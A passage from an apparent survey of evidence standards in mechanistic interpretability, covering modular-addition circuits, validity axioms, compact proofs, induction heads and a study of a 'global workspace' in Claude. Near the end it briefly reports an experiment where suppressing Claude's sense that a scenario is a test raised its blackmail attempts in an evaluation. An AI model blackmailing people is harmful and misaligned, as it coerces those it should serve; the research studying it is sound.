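Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by studying the weights rather than predicting it, and the theory does not explain why the network learned these five frequencies. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) comes closer to a prediction from theory alone. Its network is simple enough to solve for the weights on paper, and the trained weights become periodic, as in that solution, with some noise.

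The account of the transformer is also incomplete. A formula with one frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. But the other 79 neurons kept their real values in that test, so it doesn't show what they do.

### A different algorithm in a similar network

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a nearly identical transformer to add modulo 59, but fixed its attention to give every token the same weight. This network also arranged the numbers in circles. From the circles alone, a researcher might have concluded that it used the same algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

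The network actually averages the two points. The midpoint between the points for *a* and *b* is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network works out which line a midpoint is on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm because the regions around the lines look like slices. It works poorly for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoints are all at the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

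The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which leads to predictions that differ between the two:

- In a Pizza network, the right answer's logit should depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent overall and to zero for certain distances. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent.
- A small change to the embedding of *a* should have the same effect as the same change to the embedding of *b*, because only their average matters. The similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in a standard one.

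With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits of the network with fixed attention. The Clock formula explained 75 per cent, although the network was not using it. Without a second formula for comparison, 75 per cent could pass for decent support. For the same reason, the 95 per cent in Nanda and colleagues' study is less informative than it looks. The low symmetry of the standard network is better evidence that transformers like theirs multiply the inputs.

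*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also reports the identities in an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the apparently different solutions share one algorithm at a more abstract level. The number of mechanisms depends partly on how detailed the description is, as it does for the networks that combine permutations.

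### Axioms for a valid interpretation

Each test in the table above covers one part of the network. An explanation could pass all of them and still fail as a whole, because small errors in successive steps can add up.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, address this with a set of axioms. They treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. One function, α, translates the network's activations into the program's values, for example from a list of numbers into "the sum is 7". Another, γ, translates the program's values back into activations. For every step, the explanation must then meet four conditions:

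| Axiom | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The values after running the network and the program from the start up to this step |
| 2. Component equivalence | The values after this step alone, when the program starts from the network's own activations |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's final output with and without the program replacing everything up to this step |
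| 4. Component replaceability | The network's final output with and without the program replacing this step alone |

Each comparison may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Researchers can estimate the failure rate by counting failures on a test set and computing a confidence interval.

Axioms 1 and 3 detect errors that build up across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2 per cent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20 per cent. With fifty steps, it could be wrong on every input, so passing axiom 2 would guarantee nothing about the whole program.

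According to Palumbo and colleagues, most of the evidence for the modular addition account resembles what axiom 2 requires, and the ablations resemble what axiom 4 requires. They found no evidence of the kind that axioms 1 and 3 require. That criticism is fair for the intermediate steps, but Nanda and colleagues did run a similar test on the final output. They replaced the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, which reduced the loss, although they had fitted the weights to the network's own logits. Palumbo and colleagues then examined the network themselves and report that the account satisfies their axioms.

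They also applied the axioms to a new case, a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the network was right 99.76 per cent of the time. In their account, it first parses the formula into clauses and then checks the possible true/false assignments to the variables, of which there are at most 32.

Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One reason they may fall short is that α works much like a probe. If α is too flexible, it may itself compute the value that the researcher attributes to the network, as Sutter and colleagues' maps did on random models.

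### Compact proofs

Testing a model on a sample of inputs doesn't show what it does on other inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of how models work to prove guarantees that cover every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it and copies what it attends to, so the model usually returns the largest number.

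A proof here is a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy by running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without knowing how it works. A correct explanation should allow a shorter calculation.

The attention head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this to show they needed to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the network is right on all the simple sequences that correspond to a sequence with more different numbers, it is right on that sequence too. Shorter proofs also rely on attention increasing with the size of the number.

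| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same, without one technique for adding up errors | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses guaranteed accuracy to measure an explanation's accuracy and proof length to measure its simplicity. A better explanation should improve one without making the other worse.

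The test is stricter than an ordinary ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the network with zeros or averages. The proof assumes that those parts take whatever values do the most damage, so researchers cannot improve the result by choosing a convenient replacement.

Gross and colleagues also compared networks using proofs of the same type. Some of their proofs treat attention as depending on a single direction, the size of the number. The guarantees tended to be better for networks in which that direction was more dominant, which the explanation therefore described more faithfully. The relationship was clearest for one type of proof, where the direction's dominance accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

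A good guarantee is strong evidence that the simplifications behind it hold for that network, but a poor one does not show that the explanation is wrong. For example, the guarantees in the last two rows of the table are based on the same understanding of the network and take about the same amount of compute, but one is twice the other because it uses a better way to add up the errors.

Accumulating errors are also a major obstacle to shortening proofs. Suppose each layer can magnify an incoming error by a factor of 3 and adds an error of 0.01 of its own. After four layers the worst-case error is 0.40, ten times the 0.04 that would result from simply adding the errors. In a real network the errors may largely cancel, but the bound must cover the worst case unless there is a reason to rule it out. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately,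 the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

Another obstacle is that people have to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove it by deriving the proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one dictionary for several layers. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron as if one feature drove it, but in ordinary crosscoders the strongest feature supplies only about 30 per cent of the total input from features. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses existing verification software to find circuits with guarantees that cover a continuous range of inputs or patched values. That software still works poorly on state-of-the-art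 models.

### Changing the training

An ability and an internal structure that appear at the same point in training may be unrelated, since training changes millions of weights at once. Even when they are related, the timing can be misleading.

In the modular addition network, accuracy on new pairs jumped between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes through the data, while the network was discarding the answers it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues also tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that the circuit for addition had formed earlier, when performance on new pairs was still flat. A researcher who looked only for changes that coincided with the jump in accuracy would have found the loss of memorised answers but missed the formation of the circuit.

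Researchers can test whether a factor causes an ability to develop by training networks with and without that factor. Nanda and colleagues did this with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never learned to handle new pairs. This is good evidence that regularisation matters, but weight decay acts on every weight in the network, so the comparison does not show which of its effects was responsible.

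Other experiments have targeted a single structure. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied language models like BERT, in which some attention heads abruptly begin to link words by their grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. The models' grammatical abilities improve afterwards. The researchers added a term to the training loss that penalised this kind of attention. Models trained under the penalty did worse on grammar, which supports the claim that the structure helps grammatical abilities develop. However, the penalty also discourages attention between those words for any other purpose, so some of the damage may come from side effects. Briefly suppressing the structure produced a better model than never suppressing it, apparently because the structure competes with other useful ways of processing text.

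Singh and colleagues used a more precise method in 2024, inspired by experiments in which neuroscientists switch neurons on and off with light. They trained small transformers on artificial data and clamped chosen activations, holding them at set values throughout training. By clamping different parts and watching how the rest developed, they identified three smaller circuits whose interaction explains why induction heads appear suddenly.

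Preventing a structure from forming and removing it after training can lead to different conclusions about whether a network relies on it for an ability. A network that never develops one mechanism can find another during training, so it may acquire the ability even if ordinary networks rely on the blocked mechanism. If the ability does not appear, the structure may have been necessary, or the intervention may have disrupted learning in some other way. Researchers can test for such disruption by applying an equally strong penalty to a structure that should not matter.

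Zhong and colleagues instead changed the architecture to find out what determines whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza. They trained many transformers with an attention strength chosen at random between 0, where every token gets the same weight, and 1, which is ordinary attention. Weak attention led to the Pizza and strong attention to the Clock. The transition was sharp, and it came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Every network in the comparison had perfect accuracy, so behavioural tests on the task would not have revealed the difference.

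Random assignment makes this a strong design, but Zhong and colleagues then excluded all networks whose embeddings did not form circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed this filter, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Attention strength may also affect whether circles form, and if it does, the networks remaining at each strength are no longer comparable. The result holds for networks with circular embeddings, but most of the networks did something else that nobody has yet explained in the same detail.

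### Predicting behaviour on unseen data

All of these experiments try to identify causes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that an interpretation can be valuable without identifying causes, if it predicts how a model will behave on untested inputs.

Researchers trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One checks only that the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other also checks that they nest properly, so that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right. The rules disagree on "())(", where the counts match but the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Strings like this appeared only in the final test.

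The 270 models differed in depth, number of heads, weight decay and random seed, and all reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings. On the new strings, 66 models always followed the counting rule, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time, and another 18 judged by the first symbol.

Li and colleagues then used only ordinary strings to look for attention heads that distinguish positions where too many parentheses have closed from other positions. Among models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. About a third of these models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

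The researchers tested whether the pattern would help with models they had not studied by setting some models aside and measuring the AUROC of several predictors on them.

| Predictor | New models with familiar settings | Models with an unfamiliar depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of such a head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Simple statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

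If researchers have already seen many models with the same settings, they can predict the rule better from the settings than from the heads. The heads are more useful when the settings are new. Easy cases also raise the 0.85, because a third of the models had only one layer, and none of those had such a head or learned to nest. The 0.73 is a fairer measure because it comes from comparing models with the same depth and weight decay.

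The researchers repeated the analysis with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. To turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". A head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary predicted the correct rule with an AUROC of 0.76. The models shared an architecture and differed essentially only in random seed and data order, so their settings could not explain the result.

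Interventions gave different results. Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses models to spread its attention evenly. Models with one type of predictive head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the head helped, but models with the other type became better at it. The second type of head therefore indicates that a model follows the nesting rule, even though it interferes with applying the rule. Ablating one head at a time showed the same pattern. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

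Li and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without knowing the mechanism. The comparison is reasonable for forecasting, but a claim about the effect of a change needs an experiment that makes the change. Someone choosing between two finished models could use the heads to predict which will nest, regardless of what the heads do. But if a developer tried to stop a model from nesting by removing a head of the second type, because it predicts nesting, they would get the opposite of what they wanted.

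The same study also shows how relying on ablation alone can mislead. Forcing the heads to attend evenly reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on the new ones. Across models, the two effects correlated at just 0.24. A researcher who ablated these heads and tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that they do nothing.

The correlational approach requires many comparable models. The parentheses models have at most 153,000 parameters, and training the whole set took about 25 hours on a modern GPU. Developers cannot train hundreds of versions of a frontier model to learn which internal patterns accompany which behaviour. They would have to collect the correlations from smaller models and assume that those correlations also hold in the frontier model, although the predictions here already weakened when only the depth and weight decay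 were new.

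## Converging evidence

In the parentheses study, forecasting and ablation gave different answers about the same attention heads. Researchers usually hope that several methods will agree, because they treat agreement as stronger evidence for a claim than any single method could supply.

The reasoning has two premises:

1. Any one method can support a false claim.
2. These particular methods go wrong for different reasons.

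If both are true, a false claim would rarely get past all the methods at once, so a claim that does is probably true.

The philosopher William Whewell described a version of this in 1840 and called it the consilience of inductions. He was impressed that Newton's law of gravitation explains both the orbits of the planets and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which are quite different kinds of fact. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin convinced most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist in a similar way. He showed that about a dozen methods, based on phenomena as different as the jiggling of grains in water and the blue of the sky, gave nearly the same figure for the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance.

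In 1981 William Wimsatt generalized the idea and called it robustness. A thing is robust if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it agree. He also warned that methods can seem independent when they are not. For example, a series of mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of animals should rarely matter, but the models shared simplifying assumptions that biased them against group selection.

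### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a researcher gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three tests always pass if the claim is true, and each passes 25 per cent of the time if it is false. All three pass. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true is now

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*),

where *q* is the chance that all three would pass if the claim were false. If the tests' errors are independent, *q* is 0.25³, or about 0.016.

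Now suppose the tests share an artefact. When the claim is false, the artefact is present 20 per cent of the time and makes all three pass. To keep each test's error rate at 25 per cent, let each pass independently in 6.25 per cent of the remaining cases, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Then *q* is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625³, or about 0.2002.

| Evidence | Chance of passing if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true |
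|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.25 | 50% |
| Three tests with independent errors | 0.016 | 94% |
| Three tests with a shared artefact | 0.2002 | 56% |

Each test is equally accurate in the last two rows, but with the artefact in the last row, the second and third tests together raise the figure only about 6 percentage points above what one test gives. A hundred more tests with the same artefact would leave it at 56 per cent. One more test with the same 25 per cent error rate, but which the artefact cannot affect, would raise it to 83 per cent.

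Biologists had a similar experience with mesosomes, pouches of membrane that they saw under electron microscopes in many kinds of bacteria prepared with various chemicals. When they froze the cells rapidly instead, the pouches largely disappeared, and biologists now regard them as a product of the chemical preparation.

Interpretability methods have shared weaknesses too. Ablation, patching and steering all edit activations, so any of them can push a network into a state it never reaches on real text. A probe and an SAE can both pick up information that was already in the input tokens. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, part of a website that proposes standards for claims about circuits, therefore counts a second run of patching with different settings as replication. It even treats mean ablation and resampling as closer to replication than to independent confirmation, because both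 make the same assumptions about what an intervention does. If researchers later find that two methods shared a hidden assumption, the claim loses the status it gained from their agreement.

Researchers could use networks with known circuits to measure how often two tools make the same errors. If each tool wrongly reports 25 per cent of the connections that do not exist, and their errors are independent, both will report about 6 per cent of them. If both instead reported 20 per cent, their agreement on an ordinary model would be much weaker evidence that a connection is real.

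### Measures that should disagree

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a requirement in 1959. If a questionnaire and ratings by friends both measure shyness, their results should agree. But the questionnaire's results for shyness should not closely track its results for an unrelated trait, such as untidiness. If they do, the questionnaire may be measuring how willing people are to admit to faults.

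Mechanistic Validity applies this to circuits. Suppose a researcher uses both edge attribution patching and an analysis of the weights to find a circuit for each of two tasks, choosing the right name and choosing a later year. Circuits for the same task found by different methods should overlap most, circuits for different tasks found by the same method should overlap less, and circuits that differ in both should overlap least. If the two circuits found by patching have a Jaccard index of 0.5, while the two methods' circuits for choosing a name have an index of only 0.4, the circuits depend more on the method than on the task.

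That ordering can also fail when the tools work correctly, because a model can use the same components for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in a mid-sized GPT-2, the circuits for indirect object identification and for questions about coloured objects shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. The comparison is more informative when the tasks have little in common.

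### Seven arguments for curve detectors

One of the earliest cases built this way in interpretability comes from Olah and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves, each at its own preferred angle. They gave seven arguments:

1. Images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible show curves.
2. The photographs that activate it most contain curves at the expected angle.
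3. Artificial images of curves activate it, while straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly.
4. When a photograph is rotated, the neuron's activity fades and a neuron for the next angle becomes active.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later neurons use its output to build shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
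7. Handmade weights based on this account reproduce much of the neuron's behaviour.

The first four arguments all depend on which images the researchers tried or generated, so all four would miss a response to a rare object that none of those images showed. The weights do not depend on a choice of images, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them of a second cause of activity, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. They therefore claimed that curves make these neurons fire and that any other cause must be rare or weak, but not that the neurons respond only to curves.

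### Six arguments for induction heads

The most ambitious case of this kind is Olsson and colleagues' *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which studies the heads that let a model continue A B C A B with C. Earlier work had used "induction head" loosely for several behaviours that tended to occur together. Olsson and colleagues defined it by two tests on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the model could not rely on familiar phrases. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit.

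Their claim went well beyond copying. They proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured it as the difference between the model's average loss on the 500th token and on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, they assembled six arguments:

1. Early in training, over roughly the same few billion tokens, induction heads form and in-context learning improves abruptly. Models with one layer, which cannot normally form induction heads, show no such jump.
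2. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a head could easily see which token came before each position. One-layer models then formed induction heads and showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.
4. In a large model, some heads that passed the copying tests also did more abstract things, such as finding the matching word in a translation of the same sentence.
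5. The known mechanism looks for an earlier token identical to the current one. With small changes it could look for a similar token instead, which would allow more general learning.
6. Measurements of induction heads and in-context learning change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism stays the same.

They then graded the evidence separately for a weaker and a stronger claim.

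| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

These grades are more useful than the number of arguments, because the six arguments are far from independent. The timing and architecture arguments both compare two curves over training, and a third development could drive both curves. Olsson and colleagues themselves noted that models might learn at that point to combine the work of different layers, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms for using context. The continuity argument adds little independent evidence, because it extends to large models whatever the other arguments establish in small ones.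 The paper reports no ablation experiment for large models.

### What later ablations changed

In 2023, Todd and colleagues described a rival mechanism involving function-vector heads, whose outputs summarise a task. If a prompt lists "hot, cold" and "big, small", these heads produce something like an instruction to give the opposite. Adding their average output to a run without examples can make the model produce opposites.

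*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a few worked examples of a task and measured its accuracy on a new one. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. Because some heads score highly as both kinds, the researchers also removed induction heads while keeping those that ranked high as function-vector heads. Accuracy then fell much less. Without this control, they would have attributed to induction heads an effect that came from function vectors.

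Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

Later evidence weakened some of the 2022 arguments more than others. The ablations in small models and the account of how a head copies still hold. The jump in training still occurs, but it may mark when a precursor forms to the mechanism that larger models end up using. The examples of abstract behaviour are weaker evidence than they were, because a head that passes a copying test may also do something else. The continuity argument is weakened most, because the balance between the two kinds of head shifts with model size.

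Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy after a few worked examples, whereas Olsson and colleagues measured the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. The later result therefore does not refute the original claim as it was measured. Much of the drop in loss could come from repeated names and phrases, which copying handles well. But the common reading of the 2022 study, that induction heads explain how large models pick up new tasks from examples, no longer looks right.

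The original account holds up better on tasks closer to copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models while they learned to predict artificial sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, which is the kind of contrast Campbell and Fiske asked for.

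Mechanistic Validity calls induction heads the strongest candidate in the literature for a claim confirmed by independent methods, citing attention patterns, weights, training dynamics, a search across models and ablation. But its sample verdict is limited to the claim that induction heads copy arbitrary repeated tokens in the GPT-2 family. The same evidence makes a very good case for copying but only a moderate one for in-context learning in general.

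### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made a larger claim, supported by even more experiments, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They argue that Claude models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report on and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in the brain when it enters a shared space that many specialised processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

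Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer at the same position and all later ones:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*), with *t*′ ≥ *t*.

The average runs over positions in 1,000 prompts. Combining *J* with the matrix that turns the last layer's activations into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average over many contexts, activating the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. The J-space consists of the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce together.

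In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The table lists some of the main lines of evidence and what each one uses from the lens. Layers are numbered from 0 to 100.

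| Experiment | Result | What the J-lens supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of cases | The directions to swap |
| Build probes for such steps from average activations, then split each in two | The J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, the rest in 28% | The split |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" | Claude named the wrong language but continued the passage in Spanish | The directions to swap |
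| Remove the ten strongest directions at each position | Two-step reasoning collapsed under the heaviest version, while judging sentiment hardly suffered | What to remove |
| Measure how strongly MLPs amplify a direction | About ten times as much as a random direction | The directions to measure |
| Remove the 1% of heads that best relay J-space content | Reports of a planted concept fell from 54% to 9% of trials | The choice of heads |
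| Feed in a blend of two country names | From about layer 38, activations settled on one country | Nothing, in the main measurement |

Nearly every experiment listed uses the lens, so a flaw in it could affect most of them at once, like the shared artefact in the calculation above.

### How independent the evidence is

*Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, makes this complaint. It argues that every part of the study relies on the J-space and that none of the many controls addresses problems in the J-space itself. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses Anthropic requested from outside researchers, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues make a more specific version of the point. They argue that because the lens selects directions by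 their effect on the model's output, those directions should have large effects inside the model even if they have little else in common. This weakens the result on amplification and, to some extent, every comparison between the J-space and the rest of the activations.

But some of the researchers' findings do not follow from how the lens was built. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what Claude reported but not its Spanish prose, although a direction chosen because it affects outputs might be expected to disturb the model's next words everywhere. The edit covered only the tokens of the question, so Claude could have continued from the unedited passage. The broad ablation avoids this problem because it covers every position, and its effects were also selective, with far more damage to some tasks than to others.

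The probes are also partly independent of the lens, since Gurnee and colleagues built them by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken step. The J-space part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of a typical probe's variance but produced most of its effect. The other part's success rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from acting through the J-space. In an arithmetic problem, a method based on average differences in activations located the intermediate results at the same depths as the lens. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks this agreement rules out many ways the arithmetic result could be spurious.

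The experiment with blended names depends least on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions and measured where the later activations fell between the two. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, they stayed near one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed. Measurements based on the lens had already placed the start of the workspace near that layer. Gurnee and colleagues had conceded that those measurements might reflect the lens more than the model, so this experiment was a useful separate test of the boundary.

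The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, had asked for this kind of test in a first draft of their commentary. They wanted to know whether a stimulus of gradually increasing strength would enter the workspace all at once, as it does in people. Evidence is more persuasive when outsiders have said in advance what to look for. But while the sharp switch supports the claim that something changes at that depth, it does not establish that a workspace begins there. Earlier research had found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of other language models without relying on any theory of a workspace.

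Nanda and two colleagues also repeated part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results on translation and typing errors, and saw weak or moderate effects in experiments on reports and on instructions to think about something. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the unspoken step in Claude took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence that Claude works out the step first, but in Qwen, swapping the answer was at least as effective throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs, like France and Paris, that are closely related in the activations. Until someone tries harder questions, the evidence for the finding about unspoken steps comes mainly from Claude.

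The LessWrong post *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers compared. The logit lens is an older tool that applies the model's final decoding step directly to earlier layers. The post used 30 sequences and then 150, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original, but sample size probably doesn't explain the result, since Nanda's team used only 25 prompts. GPT-2 is a small, old model, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether small models have a workspace. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using the lens on a model without first checking that it works there than against the claim about Claude.

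Agreement between tools needs the same scrutiny. The J-lens and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, often agree about when a model suspects that it is being tested. Nanda takes this as some corroboration of both, but notes that both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. He is also wary of an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude during a test that tempts it to blackmail someone. Claude stopped saying that the scenario was a test, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. What Claude writes influences what it does next, so the edit may have worked partly by stopping it from writing certain words.

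Finally, the experiments do not all support the same claim. Butlin and colleagues separate three:

- Some representations in the model are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a global workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for a single stream suggestive. Separate modules are central to the full theory, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of them. Butlin and colleagues do not object to the word "workspace", but a reader who knows only the title of Anthropic's public summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), could easily think it claims the full theory. Nanda is convinced that Claude stores intermediate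 results in a form that many later steps can use, but is much less sure of the finer details. This difference in confidence fairly reflects which experiments would hold up if the lens turned out to be flawed.

### Unreported failures and decisive tests

Even independent methods can mislead if researchers report only those that agree. Suppose a researcher runs ten tests like those in the worked example and will publish any three that pass. If the claim is false and the errors are independent, at least three will pass 47 per cent of the time. Three published passes then raise the probability of the claim from 20 per cent to only 35 per cent. If the researcher had run only three tests and all had passed, the probability would have risen to 94 per cent. True claims always pass in this example, so any unpublished failure would have refuted the claim. Researchers can avoid this problem with little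 extra work by naming the methods before running them and reporting every result.

Some philosophers doubt that agreement between methods deserves its reputation. Robert Hudson argued in 2014 that scientists in several famous cases gained more from improving one reliable method than from adding others. One strong test can provide more evidence than several weaker ones. A test that always passes if the claim is true, and passes only 1 per cent of the time if it is false, raises the probability from 20 to 96 per cent, more than the three independent tests combined. In the network with two pathways, one well-chosen intervention established which components fed the output, which no number of ordinary inputs would have done.

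It is hard to know that a test's error rate is 1 per cent. Researchers can measure the rate on a network with a planted circuit, but they usually cannot on a large language model, where confidence in the test rests on assumptions that another method might show to be wrong. An independent check is most useful when the first test's errors are not well understood.

### When methods disagree

Jacob Stegenga pointed out in 2009 that advice to look for agreement helps little when the evidence conflicts, as it often does. Researchers should first check whether the methods measured the same thing. Olsson and colleagues measured a drop in loss, and Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on new tasks, so both can be right about induction heads. Likewise, a probe may find grammatical number in a layer where erasing it has no effect, because the information is present but no longer used.

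If the methods do address the same claim, the weight of a failure depends on how often the test detects a true effect, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose each of three tests passes 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 25 per cent of the time if it is false. Starting again from 20 per cent, three passes raise the probability to 89 per cent, while two passes and a failure raise it to only 41 per cent. But if the failed test passes only 30 per cent of the time when the claim is true, its failure hardly matters, and the probability is 70 per cent.

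For circuits, a researcher can also limit a claim to the parts that every method found. Mechanistic Validity calls these parts the robust core and considers claims about them better supported than claims about everything that any method found. Suppose one method returns 10 heads, another returns 12, and 8 are on both lists. The 8 shared heads are less likely to be false positives, provided that the methods' errors are independent. But they may not work as a circuit, because a head that only one method detects may still be essential, so the researcher has to test the core's faithfulness afresh. The core may also lack backup heads, which two methods that each remove one head at a time may both miss.

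## How much evidence is enough for a given use

In the worked example above, three independent tests raised the probability of a claim from 20 to 94 per cent. Whether 94 per cent is enough depends on what someone will do with the claim and what happens if it is wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Acting on a false claim (a false positive) costs *c*₁, and failing to act on a true one (a false negative) costs *c*₂. Acting therefore has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁ and not acting has an expected cost of *pc*₂, so it is better to act when

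*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

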